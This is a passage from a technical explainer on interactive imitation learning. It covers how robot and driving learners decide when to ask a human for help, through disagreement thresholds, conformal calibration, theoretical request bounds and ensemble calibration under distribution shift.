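Real steps are not independent, because neighbouring camera images are nearly identical. A shadow that raises the score in one image probably raises it in the next, so high scores come in runs. Suppose 1% of steps still exceed the threshold, but each high step has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The runs then last ten steps on average, so the high steps are concentrated in fewer episodes, and the share of episodes with a false alarm drops from 87% to about 19%. The two-step rule now hardly helps, because most runs last longer than two steps. The share of episodes with a false alarm under that rule rises from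 2% to about 17%.

In this example, the engineer would have to require 20 high steps in a row to get below 3%, which delays every alarm by about three-quarters of a second. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the scores over a short sliding window, as UAIL does, because recent policies can often cope with one unfamiliar image, but several in a row tend to cause errors that compound. The right window depends on how long the runs last, which the 1% figure doesn't measure, so the engineer has to count false alarms over whole episodes.

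### A threshold from human takeovers

A person who watches the learner already makes the decision that the threshold is meant to automate. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), where "HG" stands for human-gated, uses those decisions to set the threshold.

1. The program trains an ensemble on demonstrations.
2. The learner drives while the human watches, and the human takes over when the car seems to be entering an unsafe state.
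3. At that moment the program writes the ensemble's disagreement to a log.
4. The human drives back to a safe state and returns control. Only these recovery actions join the training data.
5. The program retrains the ensemble and repeats steps 2 to 4 for several rounds.
6. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of the log.

If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the numbers that make up the action, here the steering angle and the speed, then

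disagreement = √(v₁² + v₂² + …)

and, for a log of N takeovers,

threshold = (4/N) × the sum of the last N/4 disagreements.

For the robot arm whose ensemble members disagreed only about the grip, this score is 0.7, where ThriftyDAgger's average was 0.1.

Suppose the log has 12 entries and the last three are 0.30, 0.42 and 0.36. The threshold is the mean of those three, 0.36. Kelly and colleagues use only the late entries because those come from policies that resemble the finished one. They contrast this with an earlier method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, which set its threshold at three times the average distance between neighbouring examples in the data.

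Using the average as the threshold also has drawbacks. In the example, one of the three takeovers happened at 0.30, where an alarm set to 0.36 would not have sounded. A takeover at the narrow gate, where the members agree, would add a low value to the log, which would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms on every other road. A driver who reacts late raises the threshold if the disagreement keeps rising until the takeover. The log also omits the moments when the human saw no need to take over, so it can't be used to work out how many false alarms a threshold would cause. Kelly and colleagues add that the method does not suit tasks in which a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

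Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the learner had to weave between cars parked about 30 metres apart. All the policies started from 10,000 of the expert's labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's policy improved faster and more steadily than policies from plain DAgger and behaviour cloning. Plain DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers suspect that the expert's labels got worse as the learner took more of the control, because the car then seemed to respond to the wheel with a delay.

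To test the threshold, they started the finished policy from random states, some with disagreement below the threshold and some with disagreement above it. All the starting states came from the same range of positions, headings and speeds.

| Disagreement at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
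| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

The starting positions reached 6 metres to either side of the median, but the two lanes together are only 6 metres wide, so some of the cars may have started outside the road. High disagreement is unsurprising there, which may explain part of the large gap.

In a second test, Kelly and colleagues checked the threshold against a map of the road to see whether disagreement was low in free space and high over parked cars and the ground beyond the road's edge. Over 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best value on every measure they used. Raising it by a fairly small factor marked dangerous places as safe.

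Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. In 5,000 recorded steps each, or roughly a kilometre, the behaviour-cloning policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, plain DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They say this is too little data for firm conclusions. The program did not use the threshold to ask for help in any of these experiments, so they do not show how early the alarm would sound or how often it would be wrong.

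### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, the engineer first chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the method then calculates the threshold. It works with any score, whatever the distribution of its values. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) applies it to whole episodes, which avoids the problem of repeated tests. The procedure for the car and its ensemble is as follows.

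1. The engineer finishes training the ensemble and makes no further changes to it.
2. The learner drives new episodes by itself until M of them have succeeded.
3. The program notes the highest disagreement in each successful episode.
4. It sorts these M values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value in position k, where k is (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up, and δ is the acceptable share of successful episodes with a false alarm.
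5. In use, the learner asks for help as soon as the disagreement exceeds the threshold.

With M = 50 and δ = 5%, (M + 1) × (1 − δ) is 48.45, so k is 49 and the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 values. If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions as the other 50, its highest disagreement is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places. The probability of that is 2/51, or 3.9%, which is within the guaranteed limit of 5%.

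The steps within an episode can be correlated to any degree, because the argument only compares whole episodes. Checking the score at every step doesn't invalidate the argument either. The highest disagreement so far never falls, so if it passes the threshold at any point, it will still be above the threshold at the end. Agia's score never falls either, because it adds up the differences between a policy's successive plans over the episode. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the score over 50 samples before taking the highest value.

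The calibration episodes must be new because the members usually agree more closely on their own training data, so a threshold set on the training recordings would be too low. For the same reason, a DAgger learner needs a new threshold after each round of retraining.

A single threshold can be too loose for parts of an episode. Römer and colleagues found that their scores varied considerably during an episode and were often lowest at the start. They use half of the calibration episodes to find the average score at each moment and the other half to find how far above that average to set the threshold. The limit on false alarms still applies to the whole episode. A threshold that changes with time is likely to suit a robot arm that repeats one movement better than a car that may wait at a red light.

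The number of calibration episodes limits how small a δ the method can guarantee. A δ of 5% needs at least 19 episodes and 1% needs at least 99, because with fewer, k is larger than M. In a test with a real robot, Agia used the 95th percentile of only ten episodes, which can guarantee a δ no lower than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Agia also notes that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, and the threshold it gives may be too low by chance. With M = 50 and k = 49, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 28% of calibration sets, and above 10% for about 3%. Using more calibration episodes narrows this spread.

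Römer and colleagues predict a failure only when the images are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain, so combining the two scores can't produce more false alarms than using either alone. But it misses failures that raise only one of the scores. Agia's method raises an alarm when either of two detectors does, which finds more kinds of failure, but in the worst case its false alarm rate is the sum of the two detectors' rates.

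### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits only false alarms, and it holds even if the score has no connection with failure. If the program used a random number drawn at the start of each episode as the score, conformal prediction would still keep false alarms below 5%, but the alarm would detect only about 5% of failures. Agia notes that a guarantee about detecting failures would require calibrating on examples of failures, which are costly or dangerous to collect.

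The guarantee also depends on new episodes resembling the calibration episodes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists changes in the surroundings, worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators as reasons they may not. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, report the same weakness in failure detectors for vision-language-action models. For the car, successful calibration drives contain little or no time on the gravel shoulder, so the guarantee does not cover the place where the learner most needs help.

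One of Agia's experiments shows how badly a calibrated threshold can fail when the task changes. Two simulated robots had to close a box, and Agia calibrated several scores on 50 successful episodes before changing the dimensions of the box. One score measured how far the policy's internal encoding of the camera images was from the encodings in the calibration episodes. With familiar boxes, it gave a false alarm in 2% of successful episodes. The policy still succeeded 41% of the time with the new boxes, but the score gave a false alarm in every successful episode because it was high for unfamiliar boxes even when the policy could handle them.

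Agia's own score gave false alarms in 6% of successful episodes with familiar boxes and 7% with new ones. Conformal prediction set both thresholds in the same way, so the difference in false alarms came from the scores, and only a test with new boxes could have revealed it.

### Updating the threshold during use

If conditions change after calibration, the expert's latest answers are evidence about the new conditions. ConformalDAgger, from *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), uses these answers to adjust an interval around the learner's action. The interval's width changes whenever the expert gives a label. The full method keeps a separate value for each side of the interval, but a single distance q is enough to show how it works.

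1. The learner predicts an action a, and the interval runs from a − q to a + q.
2. If the interval is wider than a threshold, the learner asks for help. The human may also step in without a request.
3. If the expert gives an action, the program checks whether it is inside the interval and changes q by (γ/p) × (miss − α). Here miss is 1 if the action is outside and 0 if it is inside, α is the target share of misses, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving a label at that moment.
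4. If no label arrives, q stays the same.
5. After the episode, the program adds the new labels to the data and retrains the policy.

Suppose the learner steers 5 degrees to the right and q is 2, so the interval runs from 3 to 7 degrees. Let γ be 0.1 degrees, p be 0.2 and α be 10%. If the driver steers 8 degrees, the interval misses and q grows by 0.45 to 2.45. If the driver steers 6 degrees, q shrinks by 0.05 to 1.95. Nine hits cancel one miss, so q tends to settle where one label in ten is a miss. Dividing by p makes each label change q more when labels are rare.

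Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the share of misses can be from α after T steps. With a constant γ and p, and a largest possible error of B, the limit is

(B + γ/p) / (γ × T).

The proof does not assume that conditions stay the same. With B = 10 degrees and the values above, the limit is 105/T. After 100 steps, the maximum length of a task in their simulation, the limit is 105 percentage points, which is useless. After 10,000 steps, it is about 1 point. Setting γ to 1 degree would reduce the limit to 15 points after 100 steps, but each miss would then widen the interval by 4.5 degrees on either side. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot tasks are short, while the guarantee applies over the long run.

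The proof averages over which steps receive a label, so the limit applies to the average of many runs and not to each one. In a run that happens to receive no labels, q never changes and the interval could miss at every step. The proof also requires the right value of p. Zhao and colleagues simulated a human who steps in at random on 20% of steps. Real drivers step in mostly when the car is going wrong, so misses would be over-represented among the labels and the interval would probably become too wide.

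The main experiments tested what happens when the expert's behaviour changes. A simulated robot had to carry a cup to the place the expert preferred. The experiments ran over 15 rounds, with retraining after each one, and the expert switched to a different place in the sixth round.

| | ConformalDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's share of steps in the round of the switch | about 60% | about 30% |
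| Highest share of misses | 40% | 100% |
| Share of misses in the last rounds | 20% | 40% |

ConformalDAgger adapted to the new place faster than EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger, and used fewer interventions than LazyDAgger. When the expert's preferred place moved in three smaller steps, ConformalDAgger again adapted faster than EnsembleDAgger. The methods performed about equally well when the expert never changed.

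EnsembleDAgger had little chance of detecting the switch. The robot was still in familiar states, and all three members had learned to go to the old place, so their predictions agreed. Only a new label could show that the expert now wanted something else. ConformalDAgger could detect the switch only because the simulated human stepped in from time to time and provided such labels.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues changed the robot's surroundings by moving its starting position, and ConformalDAgger did no better than EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger sets q from recent labels, not the current image, so its interval is no wider when the car first reaches the gravel shoulder than it was in the lane a moment earlier. The interval can widen only after the driver has corrected a mistake there. An ensemble can react to the first image of the shoulder, so the two signals might work well together.

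The final test used a real robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard with a sponge. The arm had learned from 50 demonstrations of straight strokes, and then the human began to wipe in a zigzag. ConformalDAgger's requests for help rose sharply, while SafeDAgger's and EnsembleDAgger's rose only slightly. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy produced the clearest zigzag. The ensemble in this comparison was three samples from one policy, so the result is weak evidence about a true deep ensemble.

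ConformalDAgger also requires the engineer to choose a threshold, because the learner asks for help when the interval is wider than a fixed value. In the simulation, Zhao and colleagues chose that value by hand so that the learner asked only occasionally before the switch. With a threshold half as large, the expert had to answer on 70% to 80% of steps in the first round. ConformalDAgger was less sensitive to this choice than the other methods, but at three times the chosen value it could fail to ask at all.

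### A plan for testing the alarm

However the engineer arrives at a threshold, a test can show what it does in practice. A basic plan has six steps.

1. Fix the policy, the score and the threshold before the test begins.
2. Let the learner complete every episode alone, and record when the alarm would have sounded.
3. Count the successful episodes with an alarm (false alarms) and the failed episodes without one (missed failures).
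4. For each failure that the alarm detected, measure the time between the alarm and the failure.
5. Repeat the counts with the same number of requests at random moments.
6. Repeat the whole test under conditions that played no part in training or calibration.

Step 2 only works if nobody acts on the alarm, because once the driver takes over, the engineer can't know whether the car would have crashed. The test therefore belongs in a simulator or on a closed track. An engineer who can only run tests in which the driver intervenes can count the requests for help, but can't tell how many were necessary.

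The counts depend heavily on how often the learner fails. Suppose it fails in 5% of episodes, and the alarm detects 90% of those failures but also sounds in 10% of successful episodes. In 1,000 episodes, the results would be as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner fails | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Learner succeeds | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are real. If half of the episodes were failures, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Laboratory tests often have about this proportion of failures. Agia's test on a real robot used ten successes and ten failures. The proportion of real alarms also falls as the learner improves. If 1% of episodes were failures, only 9 of 108 alarms would be real, even though the detector would be no worse.

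Overall accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. The alarm in the table is right in 900 of 1,000 episodes, while an alarm that never sounds would be right in 950. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. By this measure, the alarm in the table scores 90% and the one that never sounds scores 50%. But balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common failures are, so it can't replace the count of real and false alarms a driver would face.

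**Random requests.** An alarm that sounds often will precede many failures by chance. Applied to pure noise that exceeds it on 1% of steps, the threshold from the start of this section would "detect" 87% of failures in 200-step episodes. Comparing the alarm with random requests corrects for this. Picking 140 of the 1,000 episodes at random would find about 7 of the 50 failures, compared with the alarm's 45.

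**Warning time.** An alarm that sounds as the car leaves the road counts as a detection but does not help the driver. Many studies measure the time from the start of the episode to the alarm, rather than from the alarm to the failure. An alarm at step 100 gives 80 steps of warning if the car leaves the road at step 180, but only 2 if it leaves at step 102. Average detection time also leaves out missed failures, so a detector that finds only the obvious early ones can look fast. A more useful figure is the share of all failures with enough warning for the expert to take over. Suppose the driver needs 15 steps and the detector catches 45 of 50 failures, a detection rate of 90%. If only 30 of those alarms come at least 15 steps before the failure, the useful detection rate is 60%.

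A learner that fails in 5% of episodes needs about 200 episodes to produce ten failures, and ten failures are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. In the real-robot test, Agia's score detected eight of ten failures and gave one false alarm in ten successes. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to 45%.

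**New conditions.** Rajaprakash and colleagues used separate data for training, calibration and testing, and tested on real robots with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They found that adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data improved detection. An engineer who calibrates the car's alarm on rain should test it on other conditions, such as snow or low sun, and keep the results for each condition separate. In Agia's box experiment, the encoding score's false-alarm rate was 30% over all successful episodes, but it averaged 2% with the familiar boxes and 100% with the new ones.

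## What can be proved about asking for help

Conformal prediction limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about missed failures. A few theoretical papers go further and try to prove that a learner will rarely do what the expert would not, and that it will need to ask for help less and less often.

### Acting only where the plausible models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) considers a learner whose environment never resets. What happens next may depend on everything that has happened before. DAgger's guarantee, by contrast, assumes repeated episodes, so a car wrecked in one episode is replaced before the next episode starts.

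The learner uses a list of models of the expert. Each model gives a probability for every action in every situation and has a weight that rises when the model predicts the expert's actions well.

1. It ranks the models by weight.
2. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives. The learner takes the action with that probability.
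4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the learner asks, and the expert chooses the action.
5. After a request, the program updates the weights.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, and α is 0.1. The learner keeps the first two. It drops the third because 0.07 is less than a tenth of 0.97, the sum of the first three weights, and the fourth fails the same test. If the first model gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1, and the second gives left 0.6 and right 0.4, the learner turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

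At a fork where both models give 50/50, the lowest probabilities given to each action add up to 1, so the learner never asks. On the gravel shoulder, if one model gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1, the lowest probabilities add up to 0, so it always asks. Mutual information also separates these cases, but it falls when most models agree. Under the lowest-probability rule, one model that disagrees with the rest is enough to force a request, provided the learner has kept that model.

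The rule is cautious because the lowest probability can't exceed the expert's, as long as the true model is among those kept. Suppose the first model is the true one. The learner turns right by itself with probability 0.1, and the expert turns right after a request with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The total is 0.13, compared with 0.1 if the expert had acted alone. In general, an action's probability is at most the expert's probability times (1 + the request probability), so an action the expert would never take has probability zero.

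### How strong the bounds are

Let w be the starting weight of the true model and A the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues take the request probability at each step, cube it, and add up the cubes over all time. They prove that the expected sum is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

A finite sum means that requests become rare, although they may never stop. If the request probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to about 2.6, but the learner would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

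They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is always among those kept. This probability is 99% when w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001. With these values and two actions, the limit on the sum of cubes is 4.8 × 10¹⁵. A learner that asked at every step, 25 times a second, would take about 6 million years to reach it. Making α ten times smaller raises the guaranteed probability to 99.9% but multiplies the limit by 1,000.

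In practice the learner can ask for help far less often. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using 531,441 possible models of the agent's choices. A client quits when the recommendations fit some other set of tastes much better than the client's own. They ran the simulation 20 times for 32,768 steps each, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The learner asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

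The last theorem bounds the probability of bad events, such as driving into a ditch. If an event has probability p when the expert acts throughout, the theorem gives an upper bound on its probability under the learner, counting only runs in which the true model is always kept. The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With the numbers above and a drive of 100 steps, it drops below 100% only if p is less than about 1 in 10^(1.58 million). The theorem is important in principle because it needs no upper limit on how bad the event is, but the bound is too weak to be useful in practice.

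### Objections to the minimum rule

The guarantee requires the true model to be on the list. Cohen and colleagues admit this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. They suggest including every program that runs fast enough, with a starting weight that halves for each extra bit of length. This makes the list very broad but the weights tiny. If the true program is 10 bits longer, w is about a thousand times smaller, and if α shrinks in proportion, the limit on requests grows about a trillionfold. The engineer also has to set α well below w without knowing w, and there is no general method for this.

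A false model might also match the driver perfectly for a year and then, on one particular day, predict that the driver will steer into a ditch. A learner that followed the model with the highest weight could then steer into the ditch. Under the minimum rule, the true model gives that action a probability of zero, so the learner asks for help instead, and the driver's answer lowers the false model's weight. This protection fails if false models outweigh the true one so heavily that the learner drops the true model.

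Even when the protection holds, the learner may need to ask for help many times. In an extreme case described by Cohen and colleagues, one false model differs from the expert at the first step, another at the second, and so on, so each answer rules out only one model. A long initial period in which the expert always acts helps if most false models differ from the expert early, but it can't rule out models that differ only later.

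The rule also prevents the learner from improving on the expert, because the learner never takes an action by itself more often than the expert would, even if the action is better.

### Asking only when the answer could change the action

In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both models give left the higher probability. The learner still asks for help 30% of the time because it has to reproduce how often the expert chooses each action. A learner that only needs the expert's most likely action can sometimes act without asking.

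Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, give a rule for this case. They assume that the expert's answers are noisy and that the true model belongs to a known class. With two actions, left and right, the score is the probability of right minus the probability of left. The learner considers every model in the class that stays close to its own earlier predictions on the states where it asked. Δ is the largest difference between such a model's score and the learner's score in the current state. The learner asks if Δ is at least as large as the absolute value of its own score.

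Suppose the learner's score is 0.4. If Δ is 0.3, the plausible scores lie between 0.1 and 0.7, so every plausible model gives the action "right" and the learner does not need to ask. If Δ is 0.5, the true score could be −0.1, which would change the action, so the learner asks. EnsembleDAgger uses a fixed threshold on disagreement, so it does not distinguish disagreement that could change the action from disagreement that could not.

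The bounds are easiest to read for single decisions, where an action has no effect on later states. Let m be the smallest gap between the expert's probabilities for its two most likely actions, and let the class contain N models. Leaving out constants and minor terms, the learner's total regret (its expected extra errors compared with the true model) is at most log N / m, and the number of requests is at most

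D × log N / m².

With a million models, m = 0.2 and D = 10, the limits are about 69 errors and 3,450 requests, however long the drive lasts. Halving the gap m could double the errors and quadruple the requests.

D is the eluder dimension of a class of models. It is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which, each time, some model nearly matches the expert on all the earlier situations but clearly differs on the new one. For linear models, D is roughly proportional to the number of inputs. If each model differs from the others in one situation of its own, D can be almost as large as the number of models. Sekhari and colleagues show that a large D can make many requests or errors unavoidable. For some classes, a learner that asks for help fewer than 1,000 times in a million steps will make about 1,000 extra errors in the worst case.

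The method extends to tasks with many steps, where it assumes clear answers only along the route the expert would ideally take. This assumption suits a human driver, who may be sure of the right action in ordinary traffic but not when the learner is skidding. Interaction with the expert is also essential when the expert is noisy. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings alone doubles with each extra step, reaching about a million for a task of 20 steps. A noisy driver rarely makes 20 right choices in a row, so the recordings contain few examples from the end of the best route.

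In this method, the learner asks the expert only for a label. It takes its own action first, then decides whether to ask what the expert would have done. If that action has put the car in a ditch, the answer can only help in the next episode.

### Mistakes that cannot be repaired

A low error rate can still lead to disaster. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, an error rate of 0.1%, and each mistake has a 1% chance of causing an irreparable crash. Its chance of avoiding a crash is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

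In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the chance of avoiding it over the whole run. The learner's regret is the expert's chance over the whole run minus the learner's own. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the run gets longer. The learner never observes how risky an action was, but when it asks for help, the expert's action replaces its own.

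The learner can't ask about every possible state, so an answer in one state has to be useful in others. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the learner copies the action the expert would take in a similar state, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two states. With L = 0.02 per metre, using an answer from half a metre away adds at most 1 percentage point of risk.

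Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption and with a perfectly safe expert, a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. Their proof divides a line of possible states into sections. In each section, either left or right is the safe action, and the learner can't use an answer from one section to infer the safe action in another. A wrong action is riskiest in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges.

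Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 for the whole length of the line, and the learner makes 1,000 requests in a million steps. The learner gets no answer in at least 90% of the sections, and it is wrong half the time in those. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000. Narrower sections make each mistake less risky but leave more sections without an answer.

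Requests for help can become rare if the learner knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the expert's. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states to which the policies in a class can assign actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for policies of the form "steer right if the car is more than c metres to the left". A finite VC dimension is enough only if the states are also spread out enough that they can't keep falling in the same tiny region. A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter requirement, but it removes this condition. The algorithm for two actions works roughly as follows.

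1. The program gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random, favouring those with higher weights.
2. With a small probability, the learner asks anyway, and the program lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise the chosen policy proposes an action, and the program finds the nearest logged state in which the expert took the same action.
4. If that state is too far away, the learner asks and logs the answer. If not, it carries out the proposed action.

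The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance test limits how bad each one can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that for states of n numbers, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and requests grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. The table gives the values of these two powers for a run of a million steps.

| Numbers per state | Share of steps with a request | Factor multiplying the regret |
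|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 960 (ALVINN's pixels) | 99.6% | 0.99 |

For camera images, the proof therefore allows the learner to ask for help at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues point out that the distances can be measured between features of a state instead of its raw measurements. A few well-chosen features, such as the car's position and heading, could make the bound much more useful, but only if states with similar features call for similar actions.

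The comparison also uses the same sequence of states for the learner and the expert. If the learner slowly drifts towards a ditch, the expert is scored from those same bad positions, so the drift itself doesn't count as a mistake. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner with only one attempt can avoid this kind of error with few requests for help.

### A guarantee for an ensemble

*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2023) analyses a learner that is an actual ensemble. The expert's policy doesn't have to be one the learner can represent. Each round has three steps.

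1. The program trains every member on all the labelled data, plus a random number of extra states with randomly chosen actions as their labels.
2. The learner drives, choosing each action with a probability equal to the share of members that favour it.
3. The expert labels a random sample of the states reached.

The random labels make the ensemble members differ and stop the policy from changing too sharply with each new batch. The algorithm has no disagreement threshold, and the expert labels every sampled state, so the theorem does not cover when to ask for help.

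Regret is the learner's total error over all rounds, minus that of the best single policy in the class. It grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the upper limit on average regret per round. Ross and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger requires a bowl-shaped loss. Li and Zhang instead assume that each training run finds the policy with the fewest errors on its data.

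They also need a source of extra states that covers everywhere a policy in the class might go. Coverage of σ means that no state is more than 1/σ times as common under any of these policies as it is in the source. If one policy would spend 10% of its time on the shoulder, but only 0.1% of the extra states show the shoulder, then σ is at most 0.01. At 0.01, the main terms of the regret bound are about three times as large as with full coverage. If none of the extra states shows the shoulder, there is no guarantee. The learner therefore needs examples of the places that ordinary recordings leave out, but it doesn't need the expert to label them.

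In their experiments, Li and Zhang took the extra states from earlier DAgger runs, which they admit gave their method an unfair advantage. They also tested a practical version, Bootstrap-DAgger, which resamples the labelled data and needs no extra states. On four simulated robots, each with an exact and a restricted policy class, an ensemble of five policies did better than DAgger in every case but one, where they were about equal. The benefit came from the states the ensemble visited rather than from averaging its answers, since a single policy trained on the data the ensemble had collected did just as well, while an ensemble trained on DAgger's data did not.

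Copying the expert as closely as possible can also be the wrong goal if no available policy can copy it fully. In Li and Zhang's example, one skier follows an expert onto a fast slope but can't make the next turn, and another takes an easy slope from the start. With 100 steps, the first skier has a cost of 99 and the second a cost of 1, but the first disagrees with the expert less often. A learner with low regret would almost always choose the fast slope.

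### Where five networks fall short

To apply the minimum rule to five networks that choose between left and right, an engineer can take the lowest of their five probabilities for each action. The proof by Cohen and colleagues would then hold only if one of the five modeled the driver exactly. Trained networks are approximations, and all five may give the ditch too high a probability. EnsembleDAgger's networks output only steering angles, and if the rule treated each angle as certain, even tiny differences between them would make the learner ask for help at every step.

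Five networks also can't replace the search through all plausible models in the rule by Sekhari and colleagues. Suppose 5% of the models that fit the data would steer left on the shoulder and the rest would steer right. Five models drawn independently would all steer right 77% of the time, and the learner would see no disagreement. With 100 models, this would happen 0.6% of the time. Training doesn't draw networks at random from the plausible models, so the real chance of missing the disagreement could be higher or lower.

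The ensemble theorem doesn't justify using five members either. The numbers of training runs and rounds given by Li and Zhang imply an ensemble size proportional to (u × T / g)², where u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost and g is the extra cost the engineer will accept. With u = 5, T = 100 and g = 10, that is 2,500 members before any other factors. Their tests on four simulated robots show that five can work well, but the proof does not cover those tests.

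The algorithm by Plaut and colleagues decides when to ask for help by measuring the distance to states the expert has labelled. Disagreement between five networks is a poor substitute for that distance, because the networks may agree even far from every labelled state. The algorithm also needs far more than five policies, since it keeps a weight for every policy in a set that represents the whole policy class. For a run of a million steps and a class with a Littlestone dimension of 2, that set can hold as many as 1.8 trillion policies. The running time grows with the size of the set, and Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a faster version is possible.

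## How ensemble uncertainty holds up under distribution shift

The proofs in the previous section don't cover five trained networks, so only experiments can show how an ensemble behaves when conditions change. Fog, a new town or a scratched lens would all alter what the car's camera records. The learner's accuracy may then fall, and its confidence may fall by the same amount or stay too high. Separately, its uncertainty score may or may not rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones. A learner that drives badly in fog can still ask for help there if it gives foggy images high scores, which a slightly better driver whose scores stay low can't do.

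### Measuring calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Predictions are grouped by stated confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

Suppose the learner chooses between left and right at 100 foggy junctions. At 50 of them it is 90% confident and chooses correctly 35 times (70%), so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. At the other 50 it is 60% confident and chooses correctly 30 times (60%), so the two match. Each group contains half the junctions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points. If accuracy and average confidence were both 85% in clear weather, the fog lowered accuracy to 65% but average confidence only to 75%.

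The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. An uninformative score gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three images from the lane have disagreements of 0.02, 0.05 and 1.2, and two from the shoulder have 0.9 and 23.6. The shoulder image has the higher disagreement in five of the six possible pairs of a shoulder image and a lane image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

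AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If fog multiplied all five scores by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but every score would exceed a threshold of 1 and the learner would ask for help constantly. A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the score predicts failure. In Agia's box experiment, one score was high for unfamiliar boxes even when the robots could close them.

### Corrupted photographs

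In the best-known test of calibration under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven methods on images, text and online advertising. For the main experiments, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. They tested these networks on photographs altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, which gives 80 altered versions of each test set.

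The comparison covered a single network, an ensemble of ten, MC-dropout and four other methods. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar images. The variational network is a Bayesian neural network with a bell curve over the possible values of each weight. The other two methods use less computation because they apply dropout or the variational approach only in the last layer.

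The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the 80 versions, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| MC-dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational network | 6.4 | 18.7 | not tested | not tested |
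| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Last-layer variational | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

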